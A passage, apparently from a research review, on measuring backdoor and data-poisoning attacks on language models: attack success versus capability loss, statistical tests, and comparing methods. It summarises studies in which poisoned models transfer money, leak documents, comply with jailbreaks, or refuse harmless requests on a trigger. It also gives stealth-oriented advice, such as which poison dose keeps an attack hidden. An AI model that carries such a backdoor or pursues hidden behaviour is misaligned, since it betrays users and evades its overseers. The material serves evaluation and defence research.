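With $b = 0.05$ and $c = 0.03$, the standard error is about 0.9 points, and the 95% interval is a loss of 0.3 to 3.7 points. The same answers now show that there probably was a loss. An unpaired test would need more than 5,000 questions to be as precise. Miller recommends the paired method whenever two models have answered the same questions, but it requires per-question results, which many papers don't publish.

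A paper may report "no significant drop" only because it used too few questions to detect one. If the reference model scores 70% and the poisoned model 66% on 100 questions, an unpaired test finds no significant difference. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a gain of 9 points to a loss of 17, so the poison may have seriously reduced the model's capability.

To show that a loss is small, the tester first declares a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The usual version requires the entire 90% confidence interval to lie between a loss and a gain of that size. In the example with 1,000 questions, the paired 90% interval is a loss of 0.5 to 3.5 points, which demonstrates equivalence within four points but not within three.

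A difference can be statistically significant and still fall inside the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, compared each model's scores in the two languages. Paired tests detected a difference for four models, but the differences were at most 4.8 points and the margin was 10, so the models also passed the equivalence test. A 10-point margin would be generous for a poisoned model that is supposed to go unnoticed. Declaring the margin at least lets readers see the standard and disagree with it.

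Singh calculated how many questions such a test needs. If the two models disagree on a share $d$ of the questions and the true difference is zero, the number required for an 80% chance of demonstrating equivalence within a margin $m$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

Compressed models and their originals typically disagreed on 14% of MMLU questions. At that rate, a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions and a margin of one point 8,656, and MMLU has enough for both. GSM8K requires 1,184 questions for two points but about 4,700 for one, which is several times the size of its test set. Poisoned models may disagree with their reference models more or less often than compressed ones do, so testers should measure the rate on their own pair. They will need more questions if the true loss is not zero.

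Of the 16 published claims Singh examined that a compressed model was as good as its original, none stated in advance a margin, the largest difference that would still count as equivalent. Souly and colleagues also report no significant difference on the Pythia benchmarks without giving a margin. Their differences are small enough that a formal test might well have confirmed equivalence within a few points on the larger benchmarks.

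### What an average can hide

A benchmark score stays the same if a model loses some correct answers and gains as many others. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 pairs of test results. The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models had answered different questions correctly. In the most extreme case, a 198-question test on one MMLU subject, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, so about a third of the results changed while the reported loss was zero.

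Across all the pairs, the median share of questions whose result changed was 12%, while the median change in score was 2.2 points. Some changed answers are not damage, because any small change to the model can reverse the order of two options that are almost equally probable. To find out how much change is normal, a tester could fine-tune two clean models with different seeds and count how often they disagree. If the poisoned model disagrees with each of them more often than they disagree with each other, the poison has probably had a wider effect than the change in score shows.

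An average over many subjects can also hide the collapse of one. If a model's score in one of MMLU's 57 subjects falls from 70% to the guessing level of 25% while the others stay the same, the average over subjects falls by only 0.8 points. A reader would probably dismiss that drop as noise, but the model would be useless to anyone who relies on it for that subject.

Pruning, which compresses a model by removing some of its weights, can damage some skills much more than others. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned half of the weights in Qwen 3 8B and asked it to write short answers to factual questions in nine languages. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 in Swahili. A test in English alone would have shown almost no loss. Poisoning changes a model differently, so it may not harm the same skills, but testers can't know which skills it harms without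 testing them separately.

Kaplan found the same problem with measures of safety behaviour. In a preliminary experiment, fine-tuning on harmful advice made the model clearly more self-interested, but the average over seven kinds of behaviour did not change. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two kinds that had shifted most and measured them again, a sensible precaution because the largest of several changes is often partly due to chance. The same applies to benchmarks with many subjects. If a benchmark has 57 subjects, about three would appear to change significantly at the usual 5% threshold even if none had. Retesting those subjects with new questions would show whether they had really changed.

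### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the three wrong ones. To write the answer without seeing the options, it has to produce the right words from thousands of possible tokens. Damage that slightly lowers the probability of the right answer may leave it more probable than the three wrong options but less probable than some other wording.

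Long answers are more vulnerable because errors accumulate, as with long target strings. Suppose a solution has 50 steps, each of which must be correct. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes about 61% of such solutions ($0.99^{50}$). If damage reduces its accuracy per step to 98%, the model completes about 36%. The same damage would lower the score by one point on a test of single steps and by about 24 points on a test of whole solutions.

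Wen, Sun and colleagues measured the difference by asking their pruned model the same questions in three formats. They expressed each loss as a share of the accuracy the model could have lost in that format. The loss was 21% when the model wrote its own answer, 10% when it wrote an answer after seeing the options, and 5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the options. They then looked only at questions that the original model had answered correctly both by choosing an option and by writing the answer. The pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer write the answer for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

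The pruned model often still had the knowledge, but it typically ranked the first token of the correct answer third or fourth, so greedy decoding never chose it. When a question counted as correct if any of ten sampled answers was right, the original model scored 57.0% and the pruned model 56.3%. With one greedy answer per question, the scores were 46.9% and 37.8%. As with attack success rate, allowing many attempts can hide a difference that matters to a user who asks once.

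Part of the loss may be a change of style. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". The researchers marked the second answer as wrong, although it is vaguer rather than false. Adding one worked example to the prompt also reduced the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points, perhaps because it showed the model what kind of answer to give.

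Multiple-choice tests can also exaggerate a loss, as happened when Souly and colleagues' models explained their answers instead of giving a letter. A good set of benchmarks therefore includes both multiple-choice and written answers. If a model's multiple-choice score does not fall but its written mathematics and code get worse, the damage still matters to most users, because people seldom ask chat models multiple-choice questions.

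### Changes outside capability tests

Capability benchmarks measure whether a model's answers are correct. Poisoned training data can make a model more reluctant to help, shorten its replies, or make it biased or less safe, but these benchmarks don't show those changes.

Refusals need separate tests with harmless and harmful requests. Fine-tuning without poison made Souly and colleagues' model refuse more harmless requests and made Kaplan's models refuse fewer harmful ones. Souly and colleagues' three Llama models refused no questions on ARC or PIQA, so those benchmarks did not show that the fine-tuned models had become overcautious elsewhere.

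Answer length is easy to measure, but many tests ignore it. Draganov and colleagues, who poisoned models to favour a person, country or religion, hid the poison in a dataset of very short answers, one of which explains what an API is in three words. They measured length by counting characters. Their clean reference dataset used the same instruction to be brief, so a model trained on it should also give shorter replies. Comparing the poisoned model with the original would make the attack seem responsible for the shorter replies, when producing them was the visible purpose of the dataset.

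Fine-tuning can also make a model run out of tokens before it finishes answering. In one of Kaplan's experiments, Qwen could use up to 8,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. The original model almost never ran out, but it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions after fine-tuning on correct advice and on 40% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Kaplan asked those questions again and reported the failures separately. Scoring only the finished answers would hide the problem, while marking unfinished answers as wrong would make it look like a loss of knowledge.

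Attackers often aim to change a model's tone or opinions, which factual benchmarks don't test. In experiments by Draganov and colleagues, most of the poisoned models often named the target as their favourite, while models trained on clean data almost never did. The researchers also asked the models direct questions and had a judge model decide whether something was wrong. The judge flagged the poisoned models in 100% of tests, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30%.

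The most serious side effect is that harmful training on a narrow subject can change a model's general behaviour. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, which then gave alarming answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humanity. In Kaplan's own experiment, the training set always contained 6,000 medical questions, but the share with harmful answers ranged from none to all.

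Kaplan then asked questions unrelated to medicine, such as whether the model would accept more resources or access than its task required. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much less often Qwen gave the acceptable answer than the reference model trained on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning switched on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
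| Reasoning switched off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful answers was almost indistinguishable from the reference, and Kaplan bounded the difference at three points either way. With reasoning off, the same model gave the acceptable answer 30 points less often, possibly because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers immediately. The bound holds only for the setting in which Kaplan measured it. Companies often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, and their users would then get the behaviour seen with reasoning off.

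## Why can a poisoning method look strong on one measure and weak on the other?

Testers measure the attack success rate (ASR) on targeted prompts and benign capability loss on benchmark questions. If no prompt belongs to both sets, neither score limits the other. A model that reliably distinguishes the two sets could produce the target string on every targeted prompt and still answer benchmark questions as well as the reference model does.

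Training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples allows this. If poisoned examples make up a share $\rho$ of the data, the average training loss is

$$L = (1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}} + \rho\,L_{\text{poisoned}}$$

and the model can lower both terms as long as something in the input, such as a trigger phrase, separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. But the same weights process both kinds of input, so a change that strengthens the backdoor can also disturb other abilities. How large that disturbance is depends on the details of the training.

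In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen 3 8B, which they ran as an agent handling files, email and bank transfers. One trigger was the name of a specific city in the system prompt, and one planted action was to transfer money. With a suitable learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), the backdoors had an ASR of about 100% and a false-trigger rate of about 0%. The fully fine-tuned models also completed nearly as many ordinary tasks as the original model, which completed only 50% to 69%, depending on the kind of task.

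Six models trained with LoRA at high learning rates also had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, but they completed only 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks. Some fully fine-tuned models similarly collapsed on ordinary tasks at particular learning rates, although their ASR and false-trigger rate were not unusual. Conversely, in the command-line agents that Hu and colleagues poisoned, general capability stayed flat while the ASR varied from zero to over 90%.

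### More poison

Adding more poisoned data usually raises the attack success rate (ASR) quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the rate can't exceed 100%. General capability is still far from its minimum when the ASR levels off, so it can keep falling as more poisoned data is added.

An early example is BrieFool, an attack that He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests whenever the user also asked for a short answer. Any wording of the request for a short answer could trigger the attack. The original model scored 72.6% on MMLU.

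| Poisoned share of training data | ASR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 57.5% | 72.3% |
| 5% | 92.9% | 71.5% |
| 10% | 94.3% | 69.1% |

Raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased attack success rate (ASR) by 35.4 points and lowered the MMLU score by 0.8 points. Raising it from 5% to 10% increased ASR by only 1.4 points and lowered the MMLU score by another 2.4. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would have little reason to go beyond 5%.

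He and colleagues also tested an attack that made the model reason or write badly under the trigger condition. At a 10% poisoning rate, it lowered the MMLU score further, to 67.2%. The 94.3% figure comes from the other attack, so it can't be paired with this score.

The loss is measured against the original model, so ordinary fine-tuning may have caused part of it, but fine-tuning is less likely to explain why the loss grew with the dose of poison. However, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, hardly changed (47.6% before the first attack and 47.2% at 10% poison), so the evidence for growing damage comes from one benchmark.

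A later study, *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), covered a much wider range of doses. The researchers poisoned models for use in retrieval-augmented generation, where a program looks up documents related to a user's question and gives both to the model. When the question contained a certain emoji, the poisoned model put the private documents into its answer in a disguised form. The researchers recovered the text and counted the attack as a success if the text scored above 0.5 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the originals on a scale from 0 to 1.

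The experiments poisoned between 1% and 100% of the training data for three models of about 3 billion parameters, using medical conversations, company emails and computer code. Most of the gain in attack success rate (ASR) came by the time 20% to 40% of the data was poisoned. The quality of ordinary answers was fairly stable up to about 40% and fell most at 80% and 100%, especially for code.

Raising the share of poisoned examples also lowers the share of clean ones, which reaches zero at 100% poison. Part of the capability loss at the highest doses may therefore come from too little training on clean examples of the task. Testers could separate this effect from that of the poison by keeping the number of clean examples fixed while they add poison.

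Chen and colleagues chose 40% for their main experiments. At that dose the ASR ranged from 58% to 100%, and the average quality of ordinary answers differed from that of the unpoisoned models by at most 0.03 on scales from 0 to 1. The quality scores cover only the kind of task in the fine-tuning data, so they would not show a loss in arithmetic, for example.

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a backdoor that made Qwen 3 8B produce toxic answers. With 10% poison, the attack was weak for most triggers. With 20%, the ASR exceeded 60% for three of the four triggers. Increasing the poison to 30% raised the ASR little further but substantially lowered accuracy on clean prompts.

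The point at which extra poison stops helping differs widely between studies. It was about 5% (roughly 100 examples) for BrieFool and 20% to 40% (2,000 to 4,000 examples) for *RAGLeak*. One plausible reason is that the model in *RAGLeak* must learn to copy long documents in an unfamiliar form, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write answers to harmful requests and only had to stop refusing them. A dose that is excessive for one attack may be too small for another, so testers need to measure results across the full range of doses for each attack.

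### Overlap between the attack and the benchmark

The two scores are independent only if the benchmark contains no targeted prompts. Suppose a share $q$ of its questions are targeted, the model scores $C$ on the rest, and the attack succeeds on a share $a$ of the targeted ones. If the attacker's output counts as wrong and every other output counts as right, the benchmark score is

$$S = (1-q)\,C + q\,(1-a)$$

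If the benchmark's answer key contains the attacker's output, the score is instead

$$S = (1-q)\,C + q\,a$$

The same successful attack lowers the score in one case and raises it in the other, even if the model's ability on all other questions stays the same.

Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, produced both effects. BenchDoor is their name for attacks in which the poisoned data must also raise a benchmark score, so that developers have a reason to use it. They tested Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B on three tasks:

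- On MMLU, a change in how the options were labelled made the model choose option A.
- On TweetEval, which asks whether a tweet is positive, neutral or negative, the model labelled texts about AI as negative.
- On FalseReject, which contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects, the model refused requests about two subjects, recovery from self-harm and safer drug use.

In some experiments the attacker poisoned only the training data. In others the attacker poisoned the benchmark's test questions, and a careless or dishonest developer then trained on them. The table gives Qwen's scores before and after training.

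| Task | Score on a clean benchmark | ASR | Score on a poisoned benchmark also used for training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 61.3% → 63.6% | 95.8% | 58.7% → 99.0% | 89.4% |
| TweetEval | 56.5% → 73.8% | 99.7% | 50.5% → 100.0% | 100% |
| FalseReject | 53.0% → 90.3% | 91.7% | 57.1% → 79.2% | 87.3% |

The answer keys for the poisoned versions of MMLU and TweetEval included the attacker's answers, so the backdoor itself raised scores. On MMLU, it accounts for at most 5 of the 40.3 points gained, because only 5% of the questions were poisoned. The rest came from training on the test questions. When the developer trained on reworded questions and removed those too similar to the originals, Qwen still scored 93.4% on MMLU, with an ASR of 99.4%.

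Each refusal of a targeted request counts as a success for the attacker and as a failure on the FalseReject benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the gains were smaller when the benchmark contained targeted requests.

The results for Gemma fit that explanation closely. Poisoned examples made up 266 of the 1,300 sensitive requests in the training data, or 20.5%. If the poisoned benchmark had the same proportion of targeted requests, a model that refused all of them and answered all the others would score 79.5%. Gemma had an ASR of 99.7% on separate test prompts and scored 80.2% on the benchmark. It probably answered nearly all the requests that the attack did not target, so its lower benchmark score is little evidence of wider damage.

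Testers can fix this by reporting results for targeted and non-targeted questions separately. This is easy when the tester planted the backdoor and knows the target, but harder with a broad target such as refusal, because ordinary benchmarks may contain a few targeted questions that nobody has labelled.

Overlap can also distort the attack success rate (ASR). In *RAGLeak*, even unpoisoned models had an ASR of 40% to 44% on code, because a good answer to a programming question often resembles the retrieved code. The poisoned models reached 86% to 88%, so the backdoor clearly had an effect, but the unpoisoned models already had about half that rate.

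### Useful data can hide the damage

Poisoned datasets usually contain many good examples, and these can improve the model by more than the poison harms it. If the good examples add 12 points to a benchmark score and the poison takes away 2, the score rises by 10. The benign capability loss, as usually defined, is negative even though the poison did some harm.

In *Thought-Transfer*, for example, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned a dataset of written-out reasoning, the kind developers use to teach a model to solve problems step by step. They altered the reasoning in 10 of 1,000 examples and left all the questions and final answers unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 14B on the dataset.

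One version of the attack made the model recommend an invented textbook to people who asked how to study organic chemistry. The ASR averaged 79.0% over three training runs, and the recommendation never appeared in answers to 100 questions on other topics. Another version promoted a particular VPN service in answers about online privacy, although the altered examples were all chemistry problems. Its ASR was 69.0%, and the model improved on all three reasoning benchmarks:

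| Benchmark | Original model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 78.0% | 88.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.4% | 51.0% |
| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 20.0% | 33.3% |

AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is four more correct answers, which is weak evidence by itself. The other two gains are more convincing.

These comparisons show that the dataset improves the model, which is what a developer would notice, but they don't isolate the poison's effect. That would require a reference model trained on the same 1,000 examples without the alterations. Chaudhari and colleagues come close to this comparison in an experiment that varied the share of poisoned data. The attack success rate rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with 2% poison, while benchmark scores stayed roughly level. The gain in capability therefore came from the good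 reasoning examples, and the poison apparently did little to reduce it.

In models with 1.5 or 3 billion parameters, the same reasoning dataset lowered benchmark scores instead of raising them, and the ASR was lower too. In models with 7 billion or more, both the benchmark scores and the ASR rose. Testing only a small model could therefore make the method look weak and damaging, even though it looks strong and harmless on the largest. The small models' drop in benchmark scores probably came mostly from the reasoning data rather than the ten altered examples, but confirming that would require a clean reference model of the same size.

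BenchDoor's poisoning probably also held down scores on clean benchmarks, even though all six rose, by 2.3 to 37.3 points. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of poison in Qwen's training data, the gains shrank on all three tasks. The largest gain was on FalseReject. The reference model for that task had trained only on general instructions, while the poisoned model's training data included 1,034 examples of helpful answers to sensitive requests, which easily explains why it refused fewer of them. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so small differences between shares of poison may be noise.

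An attacker can also restore the general capability that poisoning removes. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in coding agents by fine-tuning them on poisoned examples, which made the agents worse at ordinary programming. A short stage of reinforcement learning then restored the lost ability without removing the backdoor. The ASR reached 96.2% in the best case, and finished models could even outperform the clean baseline. The same attack would have looked much worse if tested before the reinforcement learning.

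### Different aims and later training

Some planted behaviours are much easier to learn than others. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models into chat assistants using good answers and human preferences. They counted an attack as persistent if it still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning, compared with an unpoisoned model.

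| Aim | Measure of success | Result after all training |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (gibberish after a trigger) | Perplexity above 100 | Persisted, in up to 100% of outputs |
| Context extraction (repeating the prompt after a trigger) | Share of the prompt that the output reveals | Persisted, with more leakage in larger models |
| Belief manipulation (favouring a product or a false fact, with no trigger) | Whether the favoured answer is more probable than its rival | Persisted as a consistent bias |
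| Jailbreaking (complying with harmful requests after a trigger) | A classifier's verdict that the answer is unsafe | No measurable increase |

Denial of service still worked when only 0.001% of training tokens, or one in 100,000, were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues tested only this attack below 0.1% because each experiment required expensive training from scratch. So the result doesn't prove that the other attacks need more poison, although they chose denial of service because it was the most potent.

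Zhang and colleagues found that the jailbreak failed because the models had never properly learned it, not because safety training removed it. Even before safety training, the models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request, which a jailbreak requires and gibberish does not. The poison did have an effect, since the trigger often made the models' answers incoherent, but the classifier tested only for unsafe answers, so it did not detect this.

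The researchers also found no significant difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models on eight benchmarks. This is limited evidence that poisoning preserved ability, because the models were weak to begin with. On four of the benchmarks, even the largest unpoisoned model scored no more than five points above guessing, so a loss of ability could hardly have shown up there.

An attack that was strong earlier can look weak at the end of training because later training removed the backdoor, and this may leave general ability mostly intact. Huang and colleagues added a second backdoor to their agents, then trained the agents to ignore its trigger and carry on with the user's task. This usually disabled the original backdoor too, with its ASR below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. The agents' completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points on average.

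The opposite can happen too, as three experiments with later training show:

| Model and later training | ASR | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B from *Thought-Transfer*, clean reasoning examples | 81% → 80% | MATH-500: 86.0% → 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B from *Thought-Transfer*, preference training on mathematics | 60% → 51% | MATH-500: 63.8% → 51.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B from *RAGLeak*, clean code examples | 88% → 86% | CodeBLEU: 0.92 → 0.81 |

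In the Llama experiment, clean training considerably lowered the model's CodeBLEU score, which compares its code with a reference solution, but hardly affected the backdoor. A tester who saw only the final model might blame the poison for a loss that the clean data caused. The preference training weakened the attack somewhat but reduced mathematical performance at least as much. Chaudhari and colleagues think the preference data contained reasoning patterns that conflicted with those the model had already learned.

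Testers can avoid much of this confusion by measuring both scores after every stage of training, because a single measurement at the end can't show whether the model never learned the behaviour or learned it and later lost it. They should also put a clean reference model through the same stages.

### Near misses and broken models

A strict match rule gives no credit for an output that is almost right. *RAGLeak* normally used a language model to recover the disguised documents, because it could cope with small mistakes in the poisoned model's output. When a fixed program was used instead, with the same backdoor, the ASR fell by 3 to 11 percentage points. The drop was largest for code, at 10 or 11 points for all three models. However, a language model might fill a gap with a plausible guess that happens to be correct.

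The success criterion can fail more seriously when an attack changes the wording. Chen and colleagues also tested an older kind of backdoor that paraphrased the private documents. On code, its ASR with Qwen was 11%, compared with 44% for the unpoisoned model. The poisoned model could hardly score below one that reveals documents only by accident, unless poisoning replaced ordinary code with something that looked different. The paraphrases may have leaked information that ROUGE-L missed, or they may have lost the content, and reading a sample would show which.

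A model can also learn to favour the attacker's answer without producing it often. Wu and colleagues trained two models with direct preference optimisation, marking the attacker's answer as the better one in each poisoned pair. After training, both models gave that answer a higher probability than the other answer in about 99% of those pairs. On new prompts, however, the ASR was only 30% for Pythia 2.8B and 7% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

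Ranking one fixed answer above another is easier than writing such an answer from scratch. The models had also seen those pairs in training, so memorisation may explain part of the gap. Qwen's helpfulness score rose from 58.2% to 76.5%. By the two usual measures, the attack mostly failed and did not reduce general capability, but the poison had clearly changed the probabilities the models assigned to answers.

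Heavy damage can lower the ASR as well as the benchmark scores. To succeed, a model has to start the attacker's output and then complete it:

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{start})$$

Suppose extra poison raises the chance of starting from 60% to 95%, but the damage to the model lowers the chance of completing from 95% to 50%. The ASR falls from 57% to about 48%, even though the trigger has become much more effective. A tester who sees only the two headline scores would think the backdoor was getting weaker.

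Whether damage to a model also weakens the attack depends on what the attacker wants the model to produce. The six badly damaged agents that Huang and colleagues trained still carried out the attacker's action every time, probably because it needed only a short, fixed series of commands. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained could produce gibberish but not a coherent jailbreak. A long document or a sensible answer needs more of the model's ordinary ability, so damage is more likely to spoil it. When attack success and general capability are both low, testers should read some outputs to targeted prompts before concluding that the poison had no effect.

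### Telling the causes apart

The next table lists the likely causes of each combination of scores and the tests that distinguish those causes. What counts as "high" or "low" depends on the task, and a difference within the benchmark's margin of error should not count as a loss of capability.

| ASR | Capability loss | Likely causes | Tests that tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The model separates targeted prompts from others well | Compare with a model trained on the same data without the poison. If the poisoned model is equally good on a sufficiently difficult benchmark, this is the likely cause |
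| High | Low | Useful training data hides the damage, or the benchmark rewards the attacker's output | The same clean comparison reveals hidden damage. Scoring targeted questions separately reveals marks earned by the backdoor |
| High | High | Too much poison, or a learning rate that is too high | Repeat the training with less poison, then with a lower learning rate, and see which change restores ability |
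| High | High | The benchmark penalises the attacker's output, or the behaviour appears everywhere | Remove targeted questions from the benchmark, and measure the false-trigger rate |
| Low | Low | Too little poison, or later training removed the behaviour | Measure the ASR after each stage of training. A fall from a high rate points to removal |
| Low | Low | The match rule rejects near misses, or the model has learned the target but seldom writes it | Read a sample of the failures, and measure the loss on the target string |
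| Low | High | The model is too damaged to complete the target | Compare outputs with and without the trigger. Broken attempts at the target that appear only with the trigger point to this cause |
| Low | High | The clean training data or a later stage of training did the damage, and the attack itself was weak | Put a clean reference model through the same training. It will show a similar loss |

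## How should methods be compared when the two measures disagree?

The attack with the highest attack success rate (ASR) may also cause the largest loss of benign capability. An attack with a higher ASR and a smaller capability loss than another is the better of the two, but if it is ahead on only one measure, the comparison depends on how much a point of lost capability matters relative to a point of ASR.

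### Dominance and the Pareto front

Consider three invented methods:

| Method | ASR | Benign capability loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 6 points |
| B | 70% | 0.5 points |
| C | 60% | 3 points |

One method dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it succeeds more often and causes less loss of general capability. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A's ASR is 25 points higher but its loss is 5.5 points greater. The methods that no other method dominates, here A and B, form the Pareto front.

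Any claim that one method dominates another must also account for measurement error. With 100 targeted prompts per method, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gap in ASR between B and C is about 13 points, so C might be the more successful attack. With 1,000 prompts per method, the margin is about 4 points. Variation between training runs adds uncertainty.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, reported results that form a Pareto front. They poisoned the preference data of Llama 2 7B so that a trigger would make its answers less helpful or less harmless, and repeated the attack with five preference-learning algorithms. The attack score is how far answer quality falls below a clean model's when the trigger is present. The stealth score is 100 minus the change in quality when the trigger is absent.

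| Algorithm | Attack score | Stealth score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 93.5 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 95.1 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 95.4 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 95.7 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 88.4 |

The top four rows form the front, because each row has a slightly weaker attack but slightly better stealth than the one above. All four dominate IPO from the attacker's point of view. Fu and colleagues call IPO the most resilient algorithm, which is true of its attack score. But its stealth score for helpfulness alone was 78.6, so the poison changed the helpfulness of ordinary answers by about 21 points. A developer who chose IPO for its resilience would get the weakest backdoor but the largest side effect.

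### Weighted scores

To rank A against B, a researcher can combine the two measures into one score:

$$\text{Score} = \text{ASR} - w \times \text{Loss}$$

The weight $w$ is the number of points of ASR worth giving up to avoid one point of capability loss. A and B tie when

$$95 - 6w = 70 - 0.5w \quad\Rightarrow\quad w = \frac{25}{5.5} \approx 4.5$$

so A wins if $w$ is below about 4.5 and B wins if it is above. C never wins, because B scores higher at any weight.

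An attacker who expects the victim to test the model carefully would put a high weight on capability loss, since a visible loss could expose the attack. A defender estimating the worst case would put a low weight on it, perhaps zero, because damage to the model's arithmetic doesn't make a backdoor less dangerous unless it leads someone to find the backdoor. Both choices are reasonable, so a combined score reported alone depends on a weight that readers might have chosen differently.

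With a weighted score, a useful method can also lose at every weight. Suppose we add a method D with an ASR of 75% and a loss of 3 points. No other method dominates D, but D never wins, because it beats B only if $w$ is below 2 and beats A only if $w$ is above 6.7. Yet D is the best choice for an attacker whose victim accepts a loss of up to 3 points and rejects anything worse, like the user in Gu and colleagues' 2017 scenario. A constant weight can't represent this attacker's preferences, because loss doesn't matter up to the limit and makes the attack fail beyond it.

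Multiplying the two measures avoids an explicit weight, but the measure that varies more across models then has more influence on the ranking. In their largest experiment, Fu and colleagues trained 21 models to mention a target such as Tesla or Donald Trump after a trigger, and multiplied each model's average attack score by its average stealth score. The attack scores ranged from 0.7 to 81.9, but the stealth scores only from 92.8 to 99.9. Ranking the models by the product gives the same order as ranking them by the attack score alone.

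### Comparing at the same loss or the same success rate

Researchers can avoid choosing a weight by holding one measure fixed and comparing the other. They can report the highest ASR each method reaches without exceeding a certain loss, or the smallest loss at which it reaches a certain ASR. Either comparison requires several results per method, for example at different poison budgets. Suppose that A and B give these results:

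| Poisoned examples | ASR of A | Loss of A | ASR of B | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75% | 0.5 | 45% | 0.2 |
| 100 | 90% | 2 | 70% | 0.5 |
| 200 | 95% | 6 | 80% | 2 |

The original comparison used method A with 200 poisoned examples and method B with 100. With a maximum loss of 0.5 points, A reaches an ASR of 75% and B reaches 70%. With a maximum loss of 2 points, A reaches 90% and B reaches 80%. If the required ASR is 80%, B loses 2 points and A loses about 1, based on linear interpolation between A's first two results. A is therefore better over the whole range that both methods cover, although the original two results were not enough to show this.

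At each of the three poison budgets, A has both the higher ASR and the greater loss of general capability, so comparing the methods at the same budget would not have settled the question. A fixed-budget comparison instead shows what an attacker who controls a certain number of examples could achieve.

The fixed level must be one the test can measure. A limit of 0.5 points on capability loss is of little use with a benchmark of 1,000 questions, where even a paired comparison can have a margin of error of nearly 2 points. Requiring an ASR close to 100% makes the comparison of losses unreliable. Between 100 and 200 poisoned examples, A gains only 5 points of ASR while its loss triples, so a small error in the ASR there becomes a large error in the loss.

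Published comparisons sometimes fix one quantity in this way. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, cite work from 2023 that compared how much data attacks had to poison to reach an ASR of 90%. Attacks that could mislabel training examples needed to poison 0.145% of the data, while attacks that kept the labels correct needed 1.5%. *BackdoorLLM*, the 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues, limits the loss of general capability for one of its attacks, which alters the model's internal activations by an adjustable amount. The researchers considered only settings that kept the perplexity of the outputs below 200, and chose the one with the highest ASR. But perplexity measures fluency, so a setting that produced fluent but wrong answers could still pass.

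*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) applies the same principle to detection. It sets a detector to flag 5% of harmless inputs, then compares how many triggered inputs the detector catches for each attack. Without that fixed rate, an attack could look easy to detect only because the detector flagged almost everything.

Comparing methods at several poisoning levels is more informative than comparing them at one. Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.01% to 5% in three models and found that the logarithm of the target's frequency rose roughly linearly. For both targets they tested, the slope was smaller for Phi-2 than for Llama 3 8B or Qwen 1.5 14B, so additional poison had less effect on Phi-2.

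The gap can also depend on the poisoning rate. Wu and colleagues, who poisoned both training data and benchmarks, found that the differences in ASR between their scenarios on MMLU and TweetEval narrowed as the poisoning rate rose, so a comparison at a high rate would have missed most of the difference. They therefore chose a rate for each task and kept it the same across scenarios, which means the scenarios can be compared only within a task.

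A researcher can also plot the curves against training length instead of poison budget, by saving checkpoints during training and measuring ASR and capability loss at each one. This takes less compute than training a new model for every budget, but the checkpoints all come from one run with one random seed, so several runs are still necessary.

### Tuning and the choice of checkpoint

A single result for each method is misleading if the researchers tuned the methods for different purposes. In the example, A's inventors may have tuned it for the highest possible ASR, and B's inventors for the smallest possible loss of general capability. The published results would then reflect these aims as much as the methods.

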